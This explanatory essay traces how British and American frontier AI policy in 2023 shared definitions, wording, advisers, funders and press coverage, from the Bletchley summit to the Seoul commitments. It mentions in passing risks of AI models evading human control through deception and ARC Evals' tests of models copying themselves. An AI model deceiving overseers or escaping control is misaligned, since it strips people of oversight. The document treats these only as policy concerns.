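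British officials acknowledged the connection, but only vaguely. They wrote that "many leading companies" had committed to six of the processes in July 2023, without saying that the companies had made these commitments to the White House. Elsewhere in the paper, they cited *Frontier AI Regulation* in a footnote about dangerous training data and mentioned an American government database of software vulnerabilities as a possible model.

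The two texts also share some unusually specific wording. The Americans asked testers to consider whether a model made it easier for people to get into "weapons development, design, acquisition, or use", and applied this to biological, chemical and radiological weapons. The British asked whether a model could help with "developing, designing, acquiring, or using" weapons of the same three kinds. The four activities come in the same order, and neither passage mentions nuclear weapons. This match is unlikely to be a coincidence. Probably either the British list was based on the American one, or both governments worked from a text that one of the companies had supplied.

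The British and American governments also dealt with the same companies. Before the summit, the UK government asked several leading companies to set out their policies in the nine areas. Its press release, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, lists six that did: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. After the summit, two lawyers at Allen & Overy, Nappert-Rosales and Finlayson-Brown, counted a seventh, Inflection, in *The UK's AI Safety Summit shows there is work to do*. If Google DeepMind is counted as Google, these seven companies also made the first promises to the White House.

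### What British officials changed

The British government wrote much more about each subject than the White House had. On red-teaming, the White House asked companies to draw on independent experts. The British paper explains what those experts would need, including enough time, versions of the model without its safeguards, and the ability to train it further. An evaluator who can test only the finished product cannot find out what someone who stole the weights could do after removing the safeguards.

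Officials also changed the emphasis of the research commitment. The American version focuses on societal risks, naming bias, discrimination and privacy. The British process covers these too, but alongside several technical problems, such as controlling a model and understanding its inner workings. Elsewhere in the paper, the government added that bias "can be difficult to define".

The biggest addition is responsible capability scaling, which comes first in the British list. Before it has a finished product and a launch date, a company using this approach decides how much risk it will accept. For example, it might decide not to release a model that makes serious cyber-attacks much more likely. It then chooses tests to show whether a model has crossed that limit, and the safeguards such a model would need. If a model crosses the limit before the safeguards are ready, the company stops developing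 or releasing it.

This went beyond the White House commitments, but it wasn't originally British, and part of it came from the United States. Anthropic had published a Responsible Scaling Policy in California in September 2023. The British government thanked the Alignment Research Center, a Californian non-profit that had promoted such policies, for contributing to its paper. In July, Anderljung and colleagues had also proposed that the results of risk assessments should determine whether and how a company releases a model.

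The White House called its commitments a first step towards "binding obligations", and the companies intended to keep them until regulations on much the same subjects came into force. Its July fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, said that an executive order was on the way. The British government, by contrast, called its paper a "potential menu" and wrote that it should not be read as "government policy that must be enacted". Where British officials took subjects from the American list, they did not also promise legislation.

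### The executive order's "dual-use foundation model"

Biden's executive order, signed three days after the British paper came out, used a different term for the most dangerous models. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, notes that the order's definition of frontier AI emphasised that it was "dual-use". The term usually describes goods with both civilian and military uses and often comes up in debates about export controls.

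The order defines a dual-use foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), can do many kinds of task, and could seriously threaten security or public health. The order's examples of such threats are making it much easier for non-experts to acquire weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyber-attacks, and evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation".

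That last phrase is nearly identical to "evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation", which is on a list in the July paper by Anderljung and colleagues. The order's other two examples are also on that list, and the only remaining item is disinformation. People drafting the order had probably read the paper or talked to someone who had. Both governments therefore seem to have drawn on the paper within four months of its publication, Britain for the name "frontier AI" and a definition, and the United States for much of its list of dangers.

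The order's reporting duty had no British counterpart. Developers of these models had to tell the federal government about their training plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of red-teaming. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters as well. The British paper suggested that companies share much of the same information voluntarily. Before training a model, a company could describe it to the government, state how much computing power it would use, where, and from which supplier, and explain why the training would be safe enough. British officials went somewhat further than the American order by asking for that explanation, but a company could decline to give it.

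### A worked example of the threshold

Until the Commerce Department could write a better definition, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers). *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains the appeal of this kind of threshold. Among models of a given type, more training computation usually means more capability. Computation is also fairly easy to measure, and a high threshold exempts small developers because only rich companies can afford to cross it.

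OpenAI has not published how much computation it used to train GPT-4. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold, so the order would not have required a report on an identical model.

For later models with published details, there is a standard approximation:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens (words and parts of words). Its training therefore took about 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or 3.8 × 10²⁵, operations. This is nearly twice the estimate for GPT-4 but only 38% of the 10²⁶ threshold. A model trained on the same amount of text would need more than a trillion parameters to reach the threshold.

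The threshold for a computing cluster was a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in just under twelve days. Real clusters run well below their maximum, so training would take longer.

The European Union's law sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, low enough to cover both GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. The American threshold, much like the scope of the voluntary commitments, was meant for models that did not yet exist. Caputo criticises both thresholds for being based mainly on training computation, because developers can also make a model more capable by giving it more computation when it answers questions.

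Britain did not adopt either number as a legal threshold. If it had chosen 10²⁶, there would be little doubt about its source, since nothing in the science makes that figure special. In February 2024 the UK government argued for binding requirements on developers of highly capable general-purpose models, but only "in the future". According to Ritchie and colleagues, it had still not introduced any by mid-2025.

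### Civil rights, workers and privacy

The executive order's sections on civil rights, workers and privacy gave tasks to federal departments. For example, the order told the Labor Department to write principles for employers on how to use AI without harming their staff. The British paper of October 2023 gives government departments no such tasks. It mentions discrimination, unemployment and effects on privacy as problems for companies to study and reduce.

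This is partly because a president can use an executive order to instruct the whole federal government, while the British paper was advice for a few companies. British ministers had also chosen to leave most harms from the use of AI to existing regulators, such as those for privacy and communications. Britain did have policy on discrimination and privacy, but kept it separate from its work on frontier AI, while Biden's order covered both.

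British officials had plenty of American material on these subjects by October 2023, including the published account of the May White House meeting. They used the parts about testing and security but little of the rest, so if they were following Washington, they did so selectively.

### From Bletchley to Seoul

The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 used the term "frontier" in an international agreement. The Centre for Future Generations' *The Bletchley Declaration and the safety of frontier AI* quotes the declaration's statement that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI", with biotechnology and cybersecurity among the areas of concern. The governments also agreed that frontier developers had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, according to a ministerial statement on the UK Parliament website. They promised to build shared scientific evidence about the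 risks, but did not set a threshold or tell companies what to do.

Some of the Declaration's language predated it. In the chair's summary, the UK government said that countries would work towards "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible" AI. This resembles the AI principles that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted in 2019. Ritchie and colleagues note that Britain had helped to develop those principles. Some of the language that Britain and the United States shared in 2023 therefore came from international work that both had already joined, so it is weak evidence that either country influenced the other.

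The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 are more specific than the Bletchley Declaration, which governments had signed. Sixteen companies from several countries made the commitments at the next summit, which Britain and South Korea hosted in Seoul. They agreed to publish safety frameworks that would set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain how the companies would stay below them. If a company could not reduce a model's risk enough, it would not develop or deploy the model at all.

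In the international agreement, companies promised the responsible capability scaling that the British paper had only suggested. The British government had taken the idea from a Californian company and non-profit, and Britain helped to persuade other companies to adopt it.

The Seoul text also includes a passage on existing good practice that covers all eight White House commitments in their original order. It repeats the American phrase "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights" word for word. It also includes the promise to use AI on great problems, with "society's greatest challenges" changed to "the world's greatest challenges". The British list from October has neither the phrase nor the promise, so the drafters must have worked from the White House list or a close copy of it.

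Britain did not adopt the American reporting duty or computing threshold, and the term "dual-use foundation model" did not replace "frontier AI" there. British influence on American wording is harder to find in these documents. British ministers spoke of "frontier systems" some six weeks before the White House used "frontier AI" in its commitments, but American researchers and companies were using similar language by then, so the White House did not need to get the term from Britain.

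### What copying can prove

The repeated definition, the list of weapons activities and the Seoul passage are strong evidence that one set of drafters used another's text, but much weaker evidence about why a government acted. Bristows' *The AI Safety Summit and Frontier AI* argues that much of the summit's focus drew on the July paper. That is plausible for the summit's vocabulary and choice of risks. But Sunak had announced the summit a month before the paper came out, so the published paper cannot explain his decision to hold it. A draft might have influenced him, since the authors had held a workshop on one, but the wording alone does not establish whether anyone in Downing Street had read it.

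Both governments also used the paper without accepting its main recommendation. Anderljung and colleagues wanted government enforcement and discussed licences for developers. Britain took their definition, perhaps only because it needed one, and offered companies voluntary measures to choose from. The United States repeated several of the dangers they described and required developers to submit reports, but not to hold licences.

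The six shared processes are also hard to interpret because companies had to agree to the commitments the White House published, and may have written some of the wording. British officials, who attributed the commitments to the companies, may have been following Washington, or they may have started from what the companies had already accepted because the companies were likely to accept it again. The finished texts would look the same in either case. Early drafts would help, especially if they showed whether a phrase came from a company or an official.

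A lack of shared wording does not prove that the two countries developed their policies independently either. Officials can agree on a policy by telephone and then describe it in their own words. The absence of "dual-use" and the figure 10²⁶ from British documents is good evidence that Britain did not copy the legal parts of the executive order, but it does not show that the two governments never discussed them.

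## People, money and organisations on both sides of the Atlantic

Government papers seldom name the people who drafted them, but advisers' employers, grants and board seats can be traced. Laurie Clarke did this for Politico in September 2023, in *How Silicon Valley Doomers are Shaping Rishi Sunak's AI Plans*. ("Doomer" is an unflattering name for someone who thinks AI could kill everyone.) She reported links between Sunak's taskforce and effective altruism, particularly Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a Californian grant-maker that gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

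Clarke found that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank that works on extreme risks, had seconded staff to the government, and that Downing Street had received a briefing on the July 2023 paper on frontier AI regulation. Jess Whittlestone, who co-wrote the paper, led the think tank's work on AI. Officials therefore had easy ways to learn of the paper's definition, which they borrowed that September. Only a briefing before 7 June, when the paper was still a draft, could help explain the summit.

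### The taskforce's partners and their funders

The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) named four partner organisations in its first progress report, published on 7 September. ARC Evals, part of the Alignment Research Center in California, had tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for the ability to copy themselves and survive without human help. The Center for AI Safety, also in California, would connect the taskforce with other scientists. Trail of Bits, a New York security company, would study cyber-attacks. The two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project would join on secondment to design tests of AI's social effects. The taskforce also planned to work with Redwood Research, a Californian safety laboratory, and with a team at the American think tank RAND.

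Several of these groups depended on the same donors. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* (2022) and Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)* (2023) are the funders' own records of their grants to the Center for AI Safety. Open Philanthropy also published its grant to the Alignment Research Center. The figures for David Krueger, a Cambridge academic who helped the taskforce plan its research, come from The Citizens (2023), a British campaign group hostile to the taskforce.

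| Recipient | Funder | Amount | Part in the taskforce's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | Open Philanthropy | $5,160,000 (November 2022) | Partner |
| Center for AI Safety | Open Philanthropy | $4,025,729 (April 2023) | Partner |
| Alignment Research Center | Open Philanthropy | $1,250,000 over two years | Its ARC Evals team was a partner |
| David Krueger | Open Philanthropy | $1,000,000 and $250,000 | Helped to plan research |
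| David Krueger | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $880,000 | Helped to plan research |
| David Krueger | Long-Term Future Fund | $200,000 | Helped to plan research |
| David Krueger | EA Foundation Fund | $10,000 | Helped to plan research |

These grants add up to about $12.8 million, more than 90% of it from Open Philanthropy. None of them went to the taskforce, which had £100 million (about $127 million) of public money. Open Philanthropy had instead spent the preceding years funding some of the few organisations that a new government team could call on.

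There were very few frontier AI researchers to hire. Hogarth wrote in the progress report that when he arrived in June, his department of roughly 1,500 civil servants employed only one. After eleven weeks the team had more than 50 years of combined experience, including time at DeepMind, Microsoft, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety. The second report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), published at the end of October, put the figure at 150 years. In the summer of 2023, anyone who had tested a large model for dangerous abilities had probably done so at an AI company or at a non-profit funded by grants like these. A government with no sympathy for effective altruism would have had to hire from much the same places.

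The partners also held differing views. Heidy Khlaaf, who led the work at Trail of Bits, had run the safety evaluation of an OpenAI programming model. She later became chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which is among the sharper critics of the attention governments give to existential risk.

### Advisers and their careers

Before he chaired the taskforce, Hogarth had written a newspaper essay calling for slower AI development. He had also invested in Anthropic, but has since sold his stake. Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, had co-founded Entrepreneur First, which backs new technology businesses. He also chaired ARIA, a government agency that funds ambitious research, and was vice-chair of the taskforce's advisory board. The Citizens report that DeepMind co-founders Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman invested in Entrepreneur First in 2017 and again in a £130 million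 funding round in 2022. The group describes Clifford as "deep in Google money", but this overstates its evidence, because the investors it names are two individuals, not Google.

The advisory board seems less closely tied to Silicon Valley than the campaign group The Citizens suggests. The group wrote about three of the seven initial members: Clifford, Paul Christiano and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whose Montreal institute had accepted money from Google. It did not discuss the director of GCHQ (Britain's signals intelligence agency), the deputy national security adviser, the chief scientific adviser for national security, or a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges. Three of those four came from the British security establishment, which has reasons of its own, independent of any American foundation, to worry about weapons and cyber-attacks.

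Christiano is the strongest case for the critics. He ran a research team at OpenAI until 2021, then founded the Alignment Research Center and later advised the British government. According to The Citizens, when Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Christiano was working for OpenAI, advising Open Philanthropy on technical matters and sharing a house with its executive director, Holden Karnofsky. Open Philanthropy disclosed these connections on its page about the grant. By 2023 Karnofsky was advising the Alignment Research Center.

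Staff kept joining from companies after the taskforce became an institute. Jade Leung left OpenAI in October 2023 to become its chief technology officer, taking what Perrigo (2024), in *Jade Leung*, calls a big pay cut. She and Divya Siddarth, one of the two secondees from the Collective Intelligence Project, had also co-written the July paper on frontier regulation. In the institute's first year, AISI listed its research leaders as Leung, Geoffrey Irving, Chris Summerfield and Yarin Gal. Irving had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, while Summerfield and Gal are Oxford academics. More recently, AISI has listed Pawan Mudigonda, a former DeepMind scientist, as a research director, and Henry de Zoete, who used to advise the prime minister on AI, as director. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the institute as staffed by alumni of OpenAI and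 Google.

### The fellows in Washington

A month after Clarke's article, Politico published a similar investigation of Washington, which Lazzaro (2023) summarised for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer, who led the Senate's Democratic majority and its work on AI, relied chiefly on three other senators, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Each had a fellow working on AI or a related area. A fourth fellow, in Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, and on two congressional committees that were helping to write AI rules.

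The arrangement was legal under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets non-profits pay the salaries of people who work temporarily in government. But Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thought it improper for fellows to work on policies in which their funder has an interest, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

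None of the offices on Lazzaro's list belonged to the White House or the Commerce Department, which produced the voluntary commitments, the executive order and the American institute. Congress passed no general law on frontier AI in this period. So most of the fellows worked outside the offices that were making American policy on frontier AI. RAND had a more direct route into that policy. The Washington Examiner reports that RAND's president, Jason Matheny, told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed" new export controls and a "key executive action" due from the White House the following week, presumably Biden's executive order. Matheny was speaking to his own staff and had reason to make their work sound important, but he was describing something specific and recent.

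### A common source or a transfer between governments

The two investigations fit the idea of one community working in both capitals better than the idea of one government instructing the other. Open Philanthropy's money reached partners of the British taskforce and staff in the US Senate. RAND researchers worked with British officials before the summit, while RAND's president was claiming a part in the American order. Christiano advised the British taskforce in 2023, and in April 2024 the Commerce Department made him head of AI safety at the American institute. Some American officials seem to have disliked the idea of appointing him. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* repeated a VentureBeat report of a "mutiny brewing" at NIST over a "leading AI doomer", who was Christiano.

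*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a 2024 article by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues in the journal First Monday, describes overlapping groups that have merged into one community and keep it going through web forums, careers advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. Members then move into companies, universities and policy organisations. If that is right, people in Washington and London could give similar advice because they learned to think about AI from the same reading lists, without instructions from each other or from a donor.

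Clifford may have encountered the same phenomenon in China. In ChinaTalk's *Matt Clifford*, an interview after the summit, he recalled visiting the Beijing Academy of AI and hearing about self-replicating systems and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. He said the list of risks was "extremely similar" to one on an online forum for effective altruists, but he did not know how much of the similarity was causal. No one suggests that Beijing took its risk categories from the White House, so the similarity between the British and American categories is poor evidence that one government copied the other.

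There are two reasons to be cautious about treating Open Philanthropy as the common source of both countries' policies. First, Politico's reporters were looking for its money and found it. Had they counted telephone calls between the Cabinet Office and the National Security Council, they might have found a network of diplomats instead. Second, the two governments did different things. Biden's order dealt at length with discrimination and workers, while Sunak's government built its summit around frontier AI. If the same donors were equally influential in both countries, something else must explain the difference, and the obvious candidate is domestic politics.

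### British ideas and American money

The fear that machines might escape human control has a long British history. In a 1951 lecture, Alan Turing, the mathematician who had broken German codes at Bletchley Park, said that people should at some stage expect machines "to take control". He credited the idea to *Erewhon*, a Victorian novel by Samuel Butler. In 1965 I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing at Bletchley, explained how it could happen. A machine that surpassed every human at intellectual work, including designing machines, could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave people far behind. He argued that the first such machine would be the last invention anyone needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

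Sunak's government made good use of this history by holding its summit at Bletchley Park. In his article before the event, Clifford presented the dangers of modern AI as coming from the "descendants" of the machines built there. A host country has good reason to claim such a lineage, but that does not show that ministers in 2023 were acting on anything Turing or Good wrote.

The universities provide a closer link. Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk began at Cambridge in 2012. The Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord were starting effective altruism during the same period. DeepMind's founders in London set out to build general intelligence, and at least one of them, Shane Legg, already worried about where that might lead.

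But money and people from abroad were involved almost from the start. Bostrom is Swedish. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who made his fortune from Skype, co-founded the Cambridge centre and invested early in DeepMind. He later led a funding round for Anthropic, and he is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund in the table above. The Californian investor Peter Thiel's firm was also among DeepMind's first backers. Good published his 1965 essay in an American book series and moved to Virginia two years later.

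Ideas from Britain shaped Silicon Valley in turn. In August 2014 Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* to his followers and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The next year he helped found OpenAI, partly because he feared what Google might do with DeepMind, which it had just bought. Open Philanthropy, which took much of its philosophy from the movement that began in Oxford, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and also became a large funder of Bostrom's institute. When OpenAI's chief executive warned Sunak about extinction in May 2023, he was repeating an argument that had spread from Oxford about ten years earlier.

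Leung's career shows how little national labels help in tracing influence. She studied for her doctorate at Oxford, helped to set up the Centre for the Governance of AI there, worked for OpenAI in California, and came back to join the British government. She could be counted as an American company's influence on Britain or as an Oxford-trained researcher returning with experience, and she is a New Zealander. Krueger had trained in Montreal and held a post at Cambridge on American grants. The usual way to test influence is to ask what Britain would have done without the Americans, but nobody can say with any confidence what Oxford would have been like without American donors, or California without Oxford's books.

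### The charge of capture

A regulator is captured when it serves the industry it is supposed to restrain. The Citizens blamed the summit's priorities on "a combined influence of Big Tech and Effective Altruism philosophy". Byline Times (2023), which published the group's findings, warned that the taskforce might sideline public safety in favour of a "neoliberal digital future". Executives are suspected of talking about a distant apocalypse to avoid discussing today's biased software and monopolies, and because strict rules might keep out smaller rivals.

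The critics meant different things by the charge. Mhairi Aitken, an ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, has argued that talk of extinction distracts people from harm that AI is already doing. Andrea Miotti, then at the London AI safety company Conjecture, takes the danger of extinction very seriously and thinks governments have given the companies that create it too much say. Luke Kemp, who belongs to the Cambridge centre's own circle, argued with Carla Zoe Cremer in 2021 that a small and unrepresentative group with one moral outlook dominated the study of existential risk. Aitken's complaint would call for a different agenda, Miotti's for much tougher treatment of the companies, and Kemp's for a wider choice of experts, so a government could address one without addressing the others.

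*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, explains how advisers could neglect present harms without being corrupt. Some effective altruists compare causes by multiplying the probability of an outcome by the number of lives it affects. If those lives include all future generations, even a 1% chance of extinction outweighs nearly any harm to people alive now. An adviser who sincerely reasons this way will give discrimination low priority, just as a lobbyist would. The paper adds that this priority suits the companies, because the risk of extinction doesn't threaten their present business models.

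A company may lose nothing by warning of extinction, but licences, tests before release and limits on training would affect the largest developers first. How companies act when such measures are close to being adopted is therefore better evidence of their intentions than their warnings. The AI Now Institute notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI told Congress that regulation was "essential" and, fifteen months later, was lobbying against what the institute calls a minor safety provision. This supports the suspicion that some companies gave warnings without being willing to accept regulation. It also suggests that the safety advocates who wanted the provision were not acting on OpenAI's behalf.

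By 2025 the same donors faced nearly the opposite accusation. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, blamed Americans' distrust of the technology on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). He relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of groups and traced more than $1 billion to a few philanthropists. Critics quoted by Politico in 2023 had feared that this money would protect technology companies from regulation, whereas Sacks feared it would lead to more regulation of them. The money might conceivably do both, by displacing one kind of rule and promoting another. Still, since the network has been accused of both serving and sabotaging the industry, a list of its grants evidently doesn't establish its purpose.

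In the British government's 2023 answer, Hogarth wrote that a neutral third party had to develop the tests, and he used the same homework metaphor as Sunak and Clifford. He added that every appointment would follow the department's policy on conflicts of interest and that its most senior civil servant would account for the money. The Citizens had asked whether the rules covered anyone besides the chairman, and formally they did. But the progress report did not list anyone's interests, so outsiders had to take compliance on trust, which was a poor answer to people who suspected a conflict.

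Ministers' representatives also denied that they were ignoring ordinary harms. Clifford told a House of Commons committee that he regarded bias, electoral interference and misinformation as "dimensions of safety". The institute's later tests concentrate on weapons, cyber-attacks and loss of control, which suggests that its programme was narrower than his definition.

Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that leaders across the political spectrum share its view that AI poses unprecedented risks, and that it supports nonpartisan work to manage them. Haydn Belfield of the Cambridge centre is among the academics who have defended research on extreme risks against the charge of capture. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, gave the simplest defence when he told Roytburg that the agreement of some wealthy people "isn't an argument against" a risk. He is right, because if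 AI could help someone make a pathogen, it could do so whoever paid for the research. The donors' wealth does matter to the separate question of why ministers heard about this danger so much more often than about others that no foundation was funding work on.

### From a tie to an effect

A grant or a former job shows only that someone had an opportunity to influence policy. Loi and colleagues claim more about Senator Heinrich. A fellow funded by Open Philanthropy joined his office in 2022, and Schumer then chose Heinrich as one of the four senators to lead the Senate's work on AI. Loi and colleagues conclude that this "demonstrates direct institutional influence channels". It does show a channel, but Heinrich had already helped to found the Senate's AI caucus in 2019, so his interest in AI may explain both why he wanted a fellow and why Schumer picked him. Showing that the fellow had an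 effect would require a bill or a vote that came out differently because of the fellow's advice, and the paper does not identify one.

Sunak announced the British summit on 7 June 2023. Hogarth became chairman on 18 June, the advisory board appeared in September, and Leung arrived in October. They took up their posts too late to have caused the decision to hold a summit, but they may have shaped what it discussed and what the institute tests. Clifford is a partial exception. He was already advising the government on the taskforce in early June, although he told ChinaTalk that he worked on the summit for only ten weeks before it began.

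Nitarshan Rajkumar joined earlier and was the only researcher Hogarth found in the department. He was a doctoral student who had paused his studies in April after Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, recruited him. Hogarth wrote in a report that Rajkumar had "materially influenced many of the bold efforts" Britain was making. The report was also a recruitment advertisement ("We need more Nitarshans!"), so Hogarth probably exaggerated somewhat. Even so, official documents rarely credit one adviser with influencing policy.

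TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gives the fullest account of Sunak's own part, citing two people with knowledge of his meeting with the three company heads on 24 May. After polite talk about economic opportunities, Sunak surprised his visitors by asking about the risks and why they had signed a declaration that compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war. He invited them to the summit he was planning and got them to agree to let his government examine new models before release. In Ritchie and colleagues' account, by contrast, the executives argued that Britain could lead such a summit. If TIME's sources are right, the prime minister had largely made up his mind before the meeting.

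However, the Center for AI Safety published that declaration on 30 May, six days after the meeting. Sunak may have seen it early, since the organisers had been collecting signatures. Alternatively, the two sources, who spoke to TIME more than a year afterwards, may have merged a later conversation with this one. Krueger, at Cambridge, had helped to initiate the declaration, and the Center is a Californian non-profit with some $9 million from Open Philanthropy.

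Clifford gives more weight to individuals in explaining what happened in 2023. He told ChinaTalk that much of it came from Sunak's own belief that there was "a limited window of time to act" and that Britain was small and nimble enough to use it. He also thought DeepMind's presence in London had mattered a great deal, because it gave politicians access to Hassabis and his colleagues. Clifford had taken investment from Hassabis and worked for Sunak, so he was not a detached judge of either man's importance, but he did see events first-hand.

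## The press and public opinion in a shared language

American warnings about AI can reach British politicians the day they appear, without translation, a grant or a seconded adviser. The two governments might therefore describe the risks in similar terms just because politicians in both countries read the same things. Three texts from the spring of 2023 show how much this explains. British ministers had to respond to two of them and hired the author of the third.

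### The pause letter

The earliest was the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. It also called for new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research.

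Americans organised the letter, but its arguments and signatures came from several countries. According to Fortune (2023), the institute's founders included Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Jaan Tallinn, co-founder of the Cambridge centre on existential risk. More than 31,000 people signed. Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak were the most famous, but The Decoder, a technology news site, also listed three DeepMind researchers and Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI in London. The letter's footnotes cite Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, written in Oxford.

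The letter is dated 22 March. It became news on 29 March, the day the Canadian scientist Yoshua Bengio signed it, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. The British government published its white paper on AI regulation the same day, so the publicity came too late to influence it. On 30 March an MP and a peer each submitted a written question about the letter.

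The technology minister, Paul Scully, was lukewarm about the letter. In a written answer on 17 April, *Artificial Intelligence* (Scully, 2023), he mentioned complaints from researchers whose work the letter cited and doubts about some of its signatures, and said the letter was "not expressly targeted towards the UK or any other government". But he claimed that the white paper's plan for a central unit to monitor risks was "aligned with the calls to action" in the letter.

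The peer had asked the Foreign Office whether it would work through the UN Security Council for a six-month pause. The department's answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), repeats that the letter was not aimed at Britain and praises international collaboration. The letter had reached Parliament within a day of making the news, but the government did not commit to a pause, which was the letter's main demand.

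LBC's *MPs raise concerns about AI ‘explosion’* describes other politicians raising the subject during questions in the House of Commons that spring. Greg Clark, the Conservative chairman of the science committee, wanted Britain to "seize the initiative" on international standards. The science secretary, Chloe Smith, replied that the government's vision was to balance innovation and the use of AI.

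American newspaper coverage reached a British minister directly on 9 May, when a peer asked about a *New York Times* report of fears among Google and Microsoft employees, including Geoffrey Hinton, a British-born pioneer of the field who lives in Toronto. Viscount Camrose (Jonathan Berry), the AI minister, replied on 22 May. *Artificial Intelligence* (Camrose 2023), another written answer, pointed to the white paper and its aim of promoting innovation. Two days later Sunak met three company heads and put his name to a statement about "existential threats". There was little sign in Camrose's department that week that newspaper coverage had been changing the government's mind.

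### Hogarth's essay on "God-like AI"

Ian Hogarth, a British investor, published his essay in the *Financial Times*, a London newspaper, in mid-April. Longreads' *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023) summarises his argument that AI could become a force "beyond our control or understanding" and might make humanity obsolete or destroy it. Hogarth wanted companies to spend more on making AI follow human intentions, to cooperate instead of racing, and to accept some government oversight.

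The essay soon found readers abroad, with American publications repeating a British warning. *Machine Learning Investor Warns AI Is Becoming Like a God*, Noor Al-Sibai's article for the American site Futurism, retold Hogarth's story of a researcher who thought artificial general intelligence might arrive at any time "from now onwards". TIME's *Ian Hogarth* calls the essay viral.

Much of what worried Hogarth had never been in a newspaper, however. He had invested in more than 50 AI companies, and told TIME he had learned things from their builders that "just weren't really visible in any public setting". His essay drew on these private conversations to make a public argument. Two months later he was running the British taskforce. The essay probably helped him get the job, since it showed ministers what he thought, but he was also a well-known investor, and officials could have found him without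 it.

By the summer, some British politicians were treating the American and British news as a single story. Parallel Parliament's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a July speech in which Lord Fairfax cited Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who thinks it may already be too late to prevent catastrophe. Fairfax then named the White House's voluntary commitments and Hogarth's appointment as two "possible causes for hope".

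### The extinction statement

On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement from San Francisco saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton, Bengio and the three company heads Sunak had met six days earlier among the signatories. Leaders of Meta did not sign. Like the pause letter, the statement had an American sponsor and international signatories, but it was much easier for a company head or a prime minister to endorse because it didn't ask anyone to stop doing anything.

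Sunak reposted the statement the same week and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this". He told broadcasters that "people will be concerned by the reports" of an existential risk and that he wanted them to be reassured, according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*. He also mentioned his meeting with the company heads the week before. The coverage gave him a reason to speak in public, but he had already heard about the danger from some of the statement's signatories.

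In a speech at the Royal Society that October, Sunak quoted the statement word for word (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*). He said that losing control of AI was among the "most unlikely but extreme cases" and that some experts thought it would never happen. But he said leaders had a responsibility to act when "so many of the biggest developers" warned of these risks.

The headlines left out Sunak's qualifications. The Independent's *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics* (2023) attributed the comparison to him with the words "Sunak warns". The Spectator's *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI* (2023) suggested "Dr Doom" as a nickname. Someone who read only the headlines would have thought the prime minister more alarmed than he said he was.

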